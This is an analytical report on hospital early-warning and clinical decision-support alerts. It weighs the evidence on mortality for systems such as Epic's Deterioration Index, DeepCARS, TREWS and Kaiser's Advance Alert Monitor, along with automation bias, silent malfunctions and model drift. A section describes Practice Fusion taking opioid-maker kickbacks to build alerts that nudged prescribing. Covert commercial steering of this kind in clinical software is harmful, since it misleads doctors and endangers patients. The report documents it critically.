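RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, connected Epic's Deterioration Index to the rapid response teams at 11 hospitals. The index is a machine-learning score based on vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a score of 60 or more triggers a red alert, which the group sends to the rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. The group published its results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings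 to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients and that the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After risk adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower.

The raw figures show a 24% fall in the odds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients. Some of the rest could come from a change in which patients counted as high-risk. Suppose 100 patients reach the threshold before the launch and 23 of them die. After the launch, nurses who know about the score record vital signs more often, so 20 milder cases also reach the threshold, and one of them dies. The death rate falls from 23% to 20%, even though the alert has prevented no deaths. Risk adjustment should remove part of this effect, but not all of it if the milder patients differ in ways the record doesn't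 show.

The fall in deaths also seems too large for extra calls to the rapid response teams to explain alone. The teams attended 25.3% of high-risk stays before the launch and 37.5% after it, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. That is 122 more stays with a call per 1,000, while the adjusted result implies about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. If the extra calls explained the whole benefit, more than one in four of them would have saved a life, mostly without a move to intensive care. The teams may also have arrived earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, and staff training may have improved care for everyone.

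The researchers don't attribute the result to the software alone. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm". RWJBarnabas Health (2026) says the group spent several years preparing, during which it adjusted the alerts, trained clinicians and monitored the tool's performance. The researchers Perry lists all work for RWJBarnabas or Rutgers, its university partner in the programme, and none work for Epic. Perry mentions no outside funder.

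*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* tested the same score at one academic hospital with a stronger design, a regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert and the response to it. Escalations of care were about 10 percentage points less common just above the threshold, with a plausible range of 1 to 20 points.

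An escalation in that study meant a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. The researchers therefore treated a call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey group treated more calls as a sign that its programme was working. Either view can be right, because a call may mean that the ward acted too late or that help came in time. A change in the number of calls alone therefore can't show whether an alert benefits patients.

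#### Three hospitals without a rapid response team

DeepCARS, a machine-learning product from the Korean company VUNO, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours from four vital signs. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, examined 164,761 admissions to three hospitals that could not afford a rapid response team. The software displayed its score and alerts beside the vital signs, but staff were not required to respond to them. In-hospital mortality was 1.26% before the launch and 1.05% after it (adjusted rate ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.90). After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21%.

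There were too few alerts to easily explain the lower death rate. If the software caused the whole reduction, the adjusted ratio of 0.85 implies that it prevented about 170 deaths after the launch. But only 1,240 admissions triggered an alert in that period, so the alerts would have had to save about one in seven of those patients. The time from an alert to critical care or to stronger antibiotics was shorter after the launch, but chance could explain both differences. The displayed score might have helped some patients who never reached the alert threshold, although the study has no data on how clinicians used it.

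Changes over time are a more likely source of error. Kim and colleagues left the year out of their main analysis because patients with and without the software overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024. In 2024, trainee doctors left their posts in a national dispute that disrupted Korean healthcare. The disruption covered almost all of the period after the launch at one hospital, which supplied 44% of the later admissions. When the researchers matched patients by hospital and year, mortality was still lower with DeepCARS (risk ratio 0.71, 0.57 to 0.89). This is evidence against a simple long-term trend, but the matching could use only years in which a hospital had patients both with and without the software. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO.

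#### Toronto and San Diego

Researchers at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto developed CHARTwatch, a machine-learning system that paged doctors about high-risk patients on the general medical wards. Their 2024 evaluation had a better check on changes over time because it also covered specialist wards that did not use the system. Deaths on the general medical wards fell from 2.1% of admissions to 1.6% (adjusted relative risk 0.74, 0.55 to 1.00), while the adjusted relative risk on the specialist wards was 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28). Relative to the change on the specialist wards, this is a reduction of about 17%, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range from a 48% reduction to a 32% increase.

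These figures also leave out deaths under palliative care. CHARTwatch sent regular emails to the palliative care team, so some dying patients may have chosen comfort care earlier and been left out of the count, as in the CONCERN trial. Some of the researchers who evaluated CHARTwatch had also invented it, and Signal 1, a start-up, has since acquired the software.

Two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego began using COMPOSER, a machine-learning sepsis alert for nurses, in December 2022. Its developers reported in 2024 that the death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from earlier data (plausible range 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, but only about five months of care with the alert. Shamim Nemati, who led the research, co-founded a company to sell this kind of software.

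A sepsis alert can also change who counts as having sepsis, because the cultures and antibiotics it prompts help meet the formal criteria. If the extra patients have mild infections, most will survive, so the death rate among patients with sepsis falls even if the number of deaths doesn't change.

### When deaths were already falling

The English researchers Honeyford, Timney and colleagues tried to allow for both problems in *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025). They used records from four NHS trusts, each of which runs several hospitals. Two trusts had introduced digital sepsis alerts, a third had introduced a paper checklist, and the fourth had a new electronic record without an alert. All the tools used fixed rules. The researchers counted deaths among patients with any infection that could lead to sepsis, because trusts recorded more sepsis diagnoses after introducing a screening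 tool.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend in deaths from before the change and compares later deaths with that projection. They adjusted for patients' age, sex, ethnicity, other illnesses and when they were admitted.

| Trust | What it introduced | Deaths in hospital within 30 days | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paper checklist | Fell, but the published figures conflict | 0.93 (0.82 to 1.05) |
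| B | Digital alert | 6.0% before, 5.2% after | 0.96 (0.88 to 1.05) |
| C | Digital alert that included blood tests | 5.0% before, 4.8% after | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.91) |
| D | Electronic record, no alert | 2.8% before, 3.4% after | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.61) |

Trust B had the larger raw fall in mortality of the two trusts with digital alerts, but no clear benefit after adjustment. Its odds of death had already been falling by nearly 4% a year, which means many of the later patients would probably have survived without the alert. Trust C had the only statistically significant benefit, despite almost no raw fall. Its odds of death had been rising by about 2.5% a year, and the estimated benefit of 17% depends on the assumption that this rise would have continued. If the odds had been about to level off for some other reason, the true benefit is smaller.

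A comparison with patients who had bleeding in the upper gut, whom a sepsis alert shouldn't affect, offers some support for the results. If care in general had improved, their mortality might have fallen, but it did not fall significantly. Trust D's result is a reason for caution, because Honeyford and colleagues think the apparent rise in deaths there reflects changes in how staff recorded diagnoses, partly due to the new electronic record. RWJBarnabas was completing a move to Epic's records when it began validating its alert in 2023, so recording habits may have been changing in New Jersey too.

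*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same research as showing lower mortality in all four trusts, but the detailed results show a fall in three, one of which used paper, and a rise in the fourth. The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public funder, paid for the work, and the researchers declared no competing interests.

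#### What staff found useful

The 2026 synopsis also reports interviews with 22 healthcare professionals at three trusts and 12 sessions in which researchers watched staff at work. Staff described alerts as reminders to look again at a patient, not as diagnoses. Less experienced staff said alerts gave them more confidence to investigate and to call a senior colleague. Alerts were less useful in intensive care, where senior staff already checked patients often.

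The alerts seemed to work best under these conditions:

- The hospital had an emergency outreach team on duty day and night.
- The patients were on general wards, with fewer senior doctors for each patient.
- Staff had used similar tools before and had regular training in sepsis.
- The alert was easy to use, interrupted little and did not compete with many others.
- The hospital had enough staff and computers.

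Two of the three sites had deliberately kept interruptive alerts to a minimum. Some staff also said that heavy workloads delayed their response and that they sometimes entered observations late. Late entry delays any alert that depends on those observations.

These findings describe what staff thought, and the study was too small to test whether any of the conditions reduced deaths. All three sites were large, well-resourced urban university hospitals, and the sample included no junior doctors, who may have had the most to gain from the alerts. The emphasis on an outreach team still makes sense, because an alert at night is of limited use if nobody can come.

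### Answered and unanswered alerts

Some researchers compare patients whose alert got a response with patients whose alert did not. Both groups are in the hospital during the same period, so changes over time don't distort the comparison. It can still be biased, because staff don't choose at random which alerts to answer, and some patients die before anyone can respond.

Suppose an alert flags 1,000 patients and responding to it has no effect. Twenty patients die before anybody reaches them. Staff judge another 80 to be beyond help and leave their care unchanged, and half of these die. Staff respond to 600 of the remaining 900, and 5% die whether or not they receive a response.

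| Patients | Alert answered | Alert unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Died before anyone could respond | None | 20 deaths in 20 |
| Judged beyond help | None | 40 deaths in 80 |
| Everyone else | 30 deaths in 600 | 15 deaths in 300 |
| **Total** | **30 in 600 (5%)** | **75 in 400 (19%)** |

Answering the alert appears to cut deaths by nearly three-quarters. The death rate in the unanswered group is still 14% without the 20 early deaths, because that group includes the patients whom staff judged beyond help. The researchers could adjust for age and vital signs, but those may not capture what a doctor knows about a patient with advanced cancer.

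The bias can also make a useful response look harmful. If staff hurry to the sickest patients and ignore alerts for those who look well, deaths will be more common among patients whose alerts were answered.

#### Confirmed sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

The best-known study of this kind evaluated TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. The alert prompts a clinician to evaluate the patient and confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis. The study, published in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by TREWS before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of about 19%.

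The comparison is harder to interpret because confirming an alert means agreeing with it. A doctor can quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious chest infection. She may take much longer with a confused patient who has no fever and several other illnesses, and that patient may be more likely to die however fast she responds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that patients do well when clinicians recognise sepsis promptly than that TREWS causes clinicians to recognise it. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

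#### Answered DeepCARS alerts in Korea

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, made a similar comparison at Inha University Hospital in South Korea. DeepCARS flagged 2,906 of the 35,627 admissions to the hospital's general wards in 2023. The researchers counted an alert as answered if staff reassessed the patient or gave additional treatment within 24 hours. Of the 1,409 patients with answered alerts, 24 died (1.7%), compared with 41 of the 1,497 others (2.7%). After adjustment, patients with answered alerts had a 35% lower risk of death (risk ratio 0.65, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.98). Cardiac arrests on the ward were 46% less common in this group.

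The unanswered group would have had about 25 deaths instead of 41 if its death rate had matched the answered group's. Patients who died before anyone could respond, or whom staff saw no point in treating further, would account for the whole difference if there were about 16 of them.

Park and colleagues excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order, which should remove many of those judged beyond help. But responding to an alert can lead doctors to write such an order. If the exclusion covered orders written after the alert, it would have removed some dying patients from the group whose alerts were answered and made the response look more effective than it was.

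Timing probably matters more. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many patients in the unanswered group had come in outside those hours. An unanswered alert may therefore partly reflect a night or weekend admission, when fewer staff are available for every kind of care. But patients with answered alerts had slightly worse early warning scores when the alert fired (an average NEWS of 4.1 against 3.8), which would tend to make any benefit of answering look smaller.

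The survival curves are also biased, because the researchers started the clock at the alert for patients with unanswered alerts and at the response for the others. A man whose alert fires at 8 a.m. and who is reassessed at 2 p.m. must survive those six hours to enter the answered group. If he died at noon, he would count as a death among the unanswered. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because patients in the answered group cannot have died between the alert and the response. A fairer analysis would start the clock for both groups at a fixed point, such as six hours after the alert, and leave out everyone who had already died.

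Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff intervened 20 to 24 hours after an alert as when they intervened within four hours. The delay may have harmed these patients, but a nurse who intervenes 22 hours after an alert is probably responding to a new crisis rather than to the alert. In that case, the patient's decline caused the late intervention.

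VUNO employees co-wrote the study, which was registered only after it had finished. Several further analyses, including one that matched similar patients, gave results consistent with the main one. But none can correct for information the hospital did not collect, and the researchers lacked data on patients' other illnesses.

### Nurses who screen alerts from another site

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, put a person between the software and the ward. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses a statistical model derived from past patients' records. Every hour it estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. At a risk of about 8%, an alert goes to a nurse at a remote centre, and nobody on the ward sees it. The process then has four steps:

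1. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and decides whether the alert needs action.
2. If it does, she telephones the rapid response nurse at the hospital.
3. The rapid response nurse assesses the patient and agrees a plan with the doctor, which may include a discussion of what care the patient wants.
4. The remote nurse follows the case to check that the plan goes ahead.

Having remote nurses review alerts first protects ward staff from many false alarms. A remote nurse might see from the record that a high pulse followed a walk to the bathroom, and dismiss the alert without interrupting the bedside nurse. Because remote nurses only review alerts, an alert is also less likely to go unanswered during a busy shift. But they can't see the patient. They may dismiss a correct alert because the record looks harmless, and nobody on the ward would know it had fired.

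Kaiser introduced the system at different times in 19 hospitals, so its researchers could compare hospitals that had it with hospitals still waiting for it. They also calculated scores at the waiting hospitals to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. Their 2020 evaluation included 15,487 hospital stays with a live alert and 28,462 in which the patient reached the alert threshold but no alert went out. After adjustment, patients with the live system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of reaching the threshold (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

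This comparison is the strongest of the non-randomised ones. It counts every patient who reached the threshold, whether or not anyone responded, so both groups include early deaths and patients who could not have been saved. Because the hospitals started using the system at different times, a general improvement in care over those years would also have helped the hospitals still waiting for it. The hospitals with the system could still have differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed, and later patients were more likely to have the live alert, as in SCREEN. Kaiser's own researchers developed and evaluated the system, with funding from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a charity.

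The result applies to the whole programme, not the score alone. Kim and colleagues point out that Kaiser substantially expanded its rapid response staff and reorganised their work. A hospital that bought a similar model but sent its alerts straight to bedside nurses would have no reason to expect the same benefit. The extra nurses might have saved lives with a simpler score, but Kaiser did not test that.

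### The Korean randomised trial

A randomised stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS recruited patients at four Korean university hospitals from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the protocol by Kim and colleagues, and the researchers expect the main results in 2027. They will compare all patients who reach the alert threshold before and after each hospital's launch, regardless of whether staff respond, which avoids the main flaw in the Inha study. Independent statisticians will analyse the outcomes. VUNO employees are among the protocol's authors and the company hosts the trial's database, but under the protocol they cannot see the outcome data until the researchers have finalised it.

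The trial's main outcome is cardiac arrest on the ward, and deaths are a secondary outcome. The trial may also be too small. Its designers calculated that they needed 7,002 patients who reach the threshold, assuming that 6.7% of them would have a cardiac arrest without the software and that DeepCARS would reduce this by 40%. But in the Inha study, only 2.1% of patients with unanswered alerts had an arrest. If the true rate is about 2%, the trial would need roughly three and a half times as many patients to detect the same relative reduction.

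Inha University Hospital is also one of the trial's four sites, even though the protocol requires hospitals that had never used DeepCARS. Staff there were trained to use the software and saw its alerts throughout 2023. If they kept any habits from that year, such as rechecking patients whose vital signs would have set off an alert, care before the launch would already be better than usual and the trial would underestimate the benefit. With only four sites, one unusual hospital could noticeably change the result.

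## How can an alert harm patients?

A clinician's review prevents some of the ways alerts harm patients, but does little against others. The University of Pennsylvania's near-hard stop delayed treatment, infections and dialysis became more common with the SCREEN sepsis alert, and irrelevant alerts cause alert fatigue. Two ethics boards let researchers test a kidney alert on 6,030 hospital patients without asking for their consent, because they accepted that an alert is harmless at worst if clinicians who disagree with it can ignore it.

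### When a correct alert makes care worse

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, so staff can miss it unless they notice a rise in creatinine in blood tests. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a fixed-rule alert for such rises at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The software randomly assigned each patient to a visible alert or a silent one. The visible alert appeared whenever a clinician who could place orders opened the patient's record. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with it, it did not reappear for 48 hours. It linked to a set of low-risk tests but gave no advice specific to the patient, such as which drug to stop.

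Clinicians did respond to the alert. For example, they ordered an intravenous fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with the alert and 34.8% of the others. But patients did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, started dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The overall death rate was the same in both groups, but the results differed between hospitals:

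| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | |

The non-teaching hospitals had about 26 more deaths in the alert group than expected from the usual-care rate. Wilson and colleagues first suspected the extra fluids, since too much fluid can make it hard to breathe. But if fluid orders rose as much at these hospitals as they did overall, only about 14 more patients received a drip, fewer than the number of extra deaths. In the researchers' own analysis, fluids also did not explain the deaths, and neither did drug exposures, consultations with kidney specialists, the type of clinician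 who saw the alert or the number of other alerts.

They suggest three other possibilities. The alert may have distracted clinicians from more important work, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. Large teaching hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that smaller hospitals lack. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

The difference may also be due to chance. If the alert had no effect, a gap this large at the non-teaching hospitals would arise about three times in 1,000, but that figure assumes the researchers had planned this comparison. They had planned to look for differences between hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so a large gap in at least one grouping is more likely to arise by chance. It would also be odd for a kidney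 alert to increase deaths without a similar rise in dialysis or in worsening kidney injury.

However, the death rate among usual-care patients at the non-teaching hospitals matched the rate among similar patients there two years earlier, so it wasn't unusually low. Adjusting for patients' characteristics reduced the relative risk to 1.58 but didn't remove the difference. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect", which a result from two hospitals can't establish.

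Later research has not settled the question. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. With alerts, kidney injury was less likely to progress, but more patients received dialysis. More specific alerts may work better. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that Wilson's next trial, with more than 5,000 participants, tested alerts about particular drugs that could worsen the injury. Clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better, though this result needs the same caution as the unfavourable subgroup result.

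If the 2021 alert did cause deaths, review by a clinician didn't prevent them. The alert could change treatment only through a clinician's decision, and almost all the patients had kidney injury, so clinicians had few false alarms to catch.

### Wrong advice and false reassurance

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured automation bias by asking 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients each. Every patient's list contained one clearly unsafe drug, and the error was serious or potentially lethal in six of the nine cases.

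The students saw no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, the software failed to flag the unsafe drug and warned against a safe one. The researchers set these alerts in advance, so the experiment used neither a clinical rule nor a machine-learning model.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
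| Missed the unsafe drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe drug, the one flagged if the alert was wrong | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The students knew that the alerts were sometimes wrong, and the researchers had told them to check every time against a drug reference built into the software. Even so, the students missed far more unsafe drugs when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software.

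On these figures, even imperfect software would help the students miss fewer unsafe drugs overall, as long as it flagged more than about 41% of them. But patients whose unsafe drugs it failed to flag would be worse off than if the hospital had no alerts. More accurate software would leave fewer such patients, although Lyell and colleagues note that people check highly accurate systems less carefully.

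The experiment can't show how much harm came from the missing alert alone, because the same cases also included a false one. A student who had just dealt with the false alert may have assumed that the software had found the only problem. The participants were also inexperienced, and no real patient was at risk.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

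Similar errors have affected real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a 2004 study of electrocardiograms that a computer program had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. At the time, such programs relied mainly on fixed rules.

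#### Do explanations help?

One possible remedy is for the software to show the reasons for its advice, so that clinicians can spot bad reasoning. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with machine-learning models in a 2023 trial. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

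Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with the heat map. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps to the biased models recovered only 2.3 points, according to Healthcare Dive, and this could be due to chance. The maps should have exposed the bias, because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. If the advice were biased in about one case in five, the losses would cancel the gains from an accurate model without heat maps.

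A heat map shows which parts of the input influenced the model's output, but the clinician still has to judge whether those parts are relevant evidence. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it communicates.

Newer studies give little reason to expect more from explanations like these. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the predictions raised it only to 88.5%, and this further gain was not statistically significant. The study measured overall accuracy, not whether the explanations helped doctors catch errors.

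*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested how doctors respond to unsafe AI recommendations in a simulated intensive care unit. The doctors stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but did not stop them all. They also spent more time looking at the unsafe recommendations, but not at the explanations that came with them. They seem to have caught errors mainly by comparing the advice with what they knew about the patient. Some followed an unsafe recommendation after a colleague encouraged them to.

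Withholding doubtful advice also solves only part of the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withheld its prediction in some cases where it was likely to be wrong, and notified clinicians when it did so. This reduced the overall effect of automation bias, but clinicians more often left a patient's condition untreated. In respiratory failure, that may be worse than treating a condition the patient doesn't have.

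Doctors may not learn from patients' outcomes that the software is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients. A supposed AI system had labelled each patient as highly or barely sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

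The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. A typical physician would therefore have seen about 19 recoveries after treatment in the first group and 12 in the second, although the recovery rates were the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. The physicians had no information about the patients except the labels, so following the labels at first was reasonable. In practice, doctors know more about each patient but rarely see 60 outcomes in quick succession.

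Clinicians reject some wrong advice when they review it, especially if they are experienced or the advice is obviously unsafe. They are less likely to catch an error when no alert appears, because nothing prompts them to check.

### Alerts that break unnoticed

Alerts can also stop working properly after a change elsewhere in a hospital's computer systems. In 2016 Adam Wright and colleagues described four such malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital, all in fixed-rule alerts. Healthcare Innovation's *CMIOs Report Frequent Clinical Decision Support Tool Malfunctions, Survey Finds* lists the causes. The last column of the table below suggests how monitoring could have caught each malfunction.

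| Malfunction | What a clinician would see | How monitoring could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An alert to check the thyroid of patients on amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped after another system changed the drug's internal code | Nothing | Weekly alert counts fall; a fictitious patient on amiodarone no longer triggers the alert |
| An alert to test children for lead stopped after somebody accidentally edited the rule | Nothing | Weekly counts fall; a second person reviews every change to a rule |
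| A software upgrade set off many spurious alerts | Alerts that make no sense | Counts jump just after the upgrade |
| A fault in an outside drug classification led an alert to suggest aspirin or a similar drug for patients already taking one | Bad advice, recognisable from the medication list | Overrides rise; a fictitious patient on aspirin triggers the alert |

A clinician could have caught the last two malfunctions by reading the alert and checking the record, but with the first two she had nothing to review. She might have remembered to order the thyroid test without the reminder, but a doctor who had relied on it for years would be more likely to forget.

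Counting alerts works best for detecting sudden changes. If patients with older amiodarone prescriptions kept the old code, they would still trigger the alert, and the count would fall too slowly for anyone to notice from week to week. Counting also can't detect an alert that has been wrong since its launch, because there is no normal count to compare with.

Errors in how a rule handles the route by which a drug is given could harm patients. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, including false alerts and missing ones. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body. For example, a rule meant for steroid tablets might also fire for a steroid skin cream. A hospital can find such errors by testing the rule on two fictitious patients, one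 taking the tablets and one using the cream.

AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* reports that nearly all the health systems in Wright's survey had experienced malfunctions, and most had at least one in the previous year. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* quotes the 2016 study's conclusion that hospitals' testing, monitoring and feedback were inadequate to catch malfunctions before they reached users.

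#### When the patients change

An alert can also become unsuitable without any fault in the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* tracked the original Epic Sepsis Model, which uses machine learning, as Covid-19 arrived in 2020. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first Covid-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

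Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't explain the whole increase. If the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, there would still have been 953 alerts, and the share would have risen to about 14%. The hospitals must also have gained patients who triggered alerts, or existing patients must have triggered them more often. The study didn't measure how many alerts were correct. Even correct alerts might not have helped, since hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis.

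The nurses caught this problem, and their complaints led the University of Michigan to pause its alerts three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. Monitoring could have caught it somewhat earlier. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts was 11% in the week beginning seven days after the first case and 15% a week later. A hospital that investigated whenever the share passed 13.5%, one and a half times its usual 9%, would have noticed in that second week.

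A count shows only that something has changed. The hospital would also have to check the records of some flagged and unflagged patients to see which had sepsis before deciding whether to pause the alerts, raise the threshold or add staff. Nurses would have been much less likely to notice if a new kind of patient had instead made the model miss more cases.

### Alerts that a drug company paid for

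Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to doctors across the US, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid manufacturer in return for using its software to influence prescriptions of opioid painkillers. In 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

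Practice Fusion had asked the manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The manufacturer's marketing department paid and helped design the alert. Both companies expected it to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours, and Practice Fusion promoted it to the manufacturer as a good return on its investment.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen similar deals to promote other drugs. It said that for some of the sponsored alerts, drug companies chose the medical guidelines, set the criteria for which patients would trigger the alert or drafted the wording. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims without a finding of liability. An alert with such criteria can work exactly as designed, so checking for malfunctions wouldn't reveal a sponsor's influence.

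MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* cites court documents for a total of more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. Neither that figure nor the settlement shows how many patients received an opioid because of the alerts, or how many were harmed.

A doctor had to write each of these prescriptions and could refuse to give an opioid to a patient who clearly shouldn't have one. But many patients with pain are less clear cases, and a prompt has most influence in those. The doctor also had no reason to suspect that a marketing department had helped to write what looked like neutral medical advice. The bias would be easier to see across thousands of patients, for example if prescriptions of extended-release opioids rose after the alert went live while those of other painkillers did not. Practice Fusion had the data to check this but had been paid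 to produce such a rise. Its agreement with prosecutors therefore required an independent organisation to review and approve any sponsored decision support before doctors saw it.

### Patients for whom alerts work less well

Good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. Suppose a system flags 80% of the 900 septic patients in one group and 50% of the 100 in another. Its overall sensitivity is 77%, even though it misses half of the septic patients in the smaller group. Machine learning can create such gaps by reproducing past mistakes. Malcom and Smith quote Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's colleagues, who gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could underestimate women's risk.

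An alert's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested the original Epic model at two county emergency departments, using 145,885 visits in 2023. When the researchers counted only alerts within a six-hour window around sepsis, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its positive predictive value was 7.6%. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half the alerts for sepsis came no earlier than its onset. In the Michigan study of hospital stays, the model had flagged 33% of patients with sepsis. The gap may be partly because the two studies counted alerts over different periods and because emergency department patients have less information in their records. County hospitals treat many of the poorest patients in the US, so a model that performs badly there could widen existing inequalities.

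Evidence on whether some patients benefit less from an alert is more mixed. Wilson's first trial of a kidney alert, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed no overall benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a later analysis of that trial, which suggested that older patients, women and people whose creatinine was normally low might benefit most. One possible reason is that creatinine that starts low can rise substantially and still look normal to a doctor who doesn't compare it with earlier results. But in the larger Yale trial, the alert's effect was similar by age, sex, race and starting creatinine. Only 946 of the 6,030 patients in that trial were Black, so it could have missed a moderate difference by race.

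A clinician might save a patient whom the software missed by examining him carefully despite the lack of an alert. But if the software missed more women than men, she could not tell from her own patients, because each missed case would look like any other patient without an alert. To detect the difference, the hospital would have to compare the software's sensitivity between groups, using every patient who turned out to have the condition, not only those it flagged. Even that comparison would miss some of the inequality if doctors were also less likely to diagnose the condition in one of the groups.

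## How safe is software that acts without a clinician's decision?

An autonomous system can't cause alert fatigue, because nobody has to read a message before it acts, but it also removes the clinician who might have noticed an error. Software already adjusts insulin doses and reads eye photographs without a clinician's decision on each case. The company Doctronic's system in Utah was designed to renew prescriptions without one too, but in October 2026 physicians were still approving every renewal.

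### Insulin doses every five minutes

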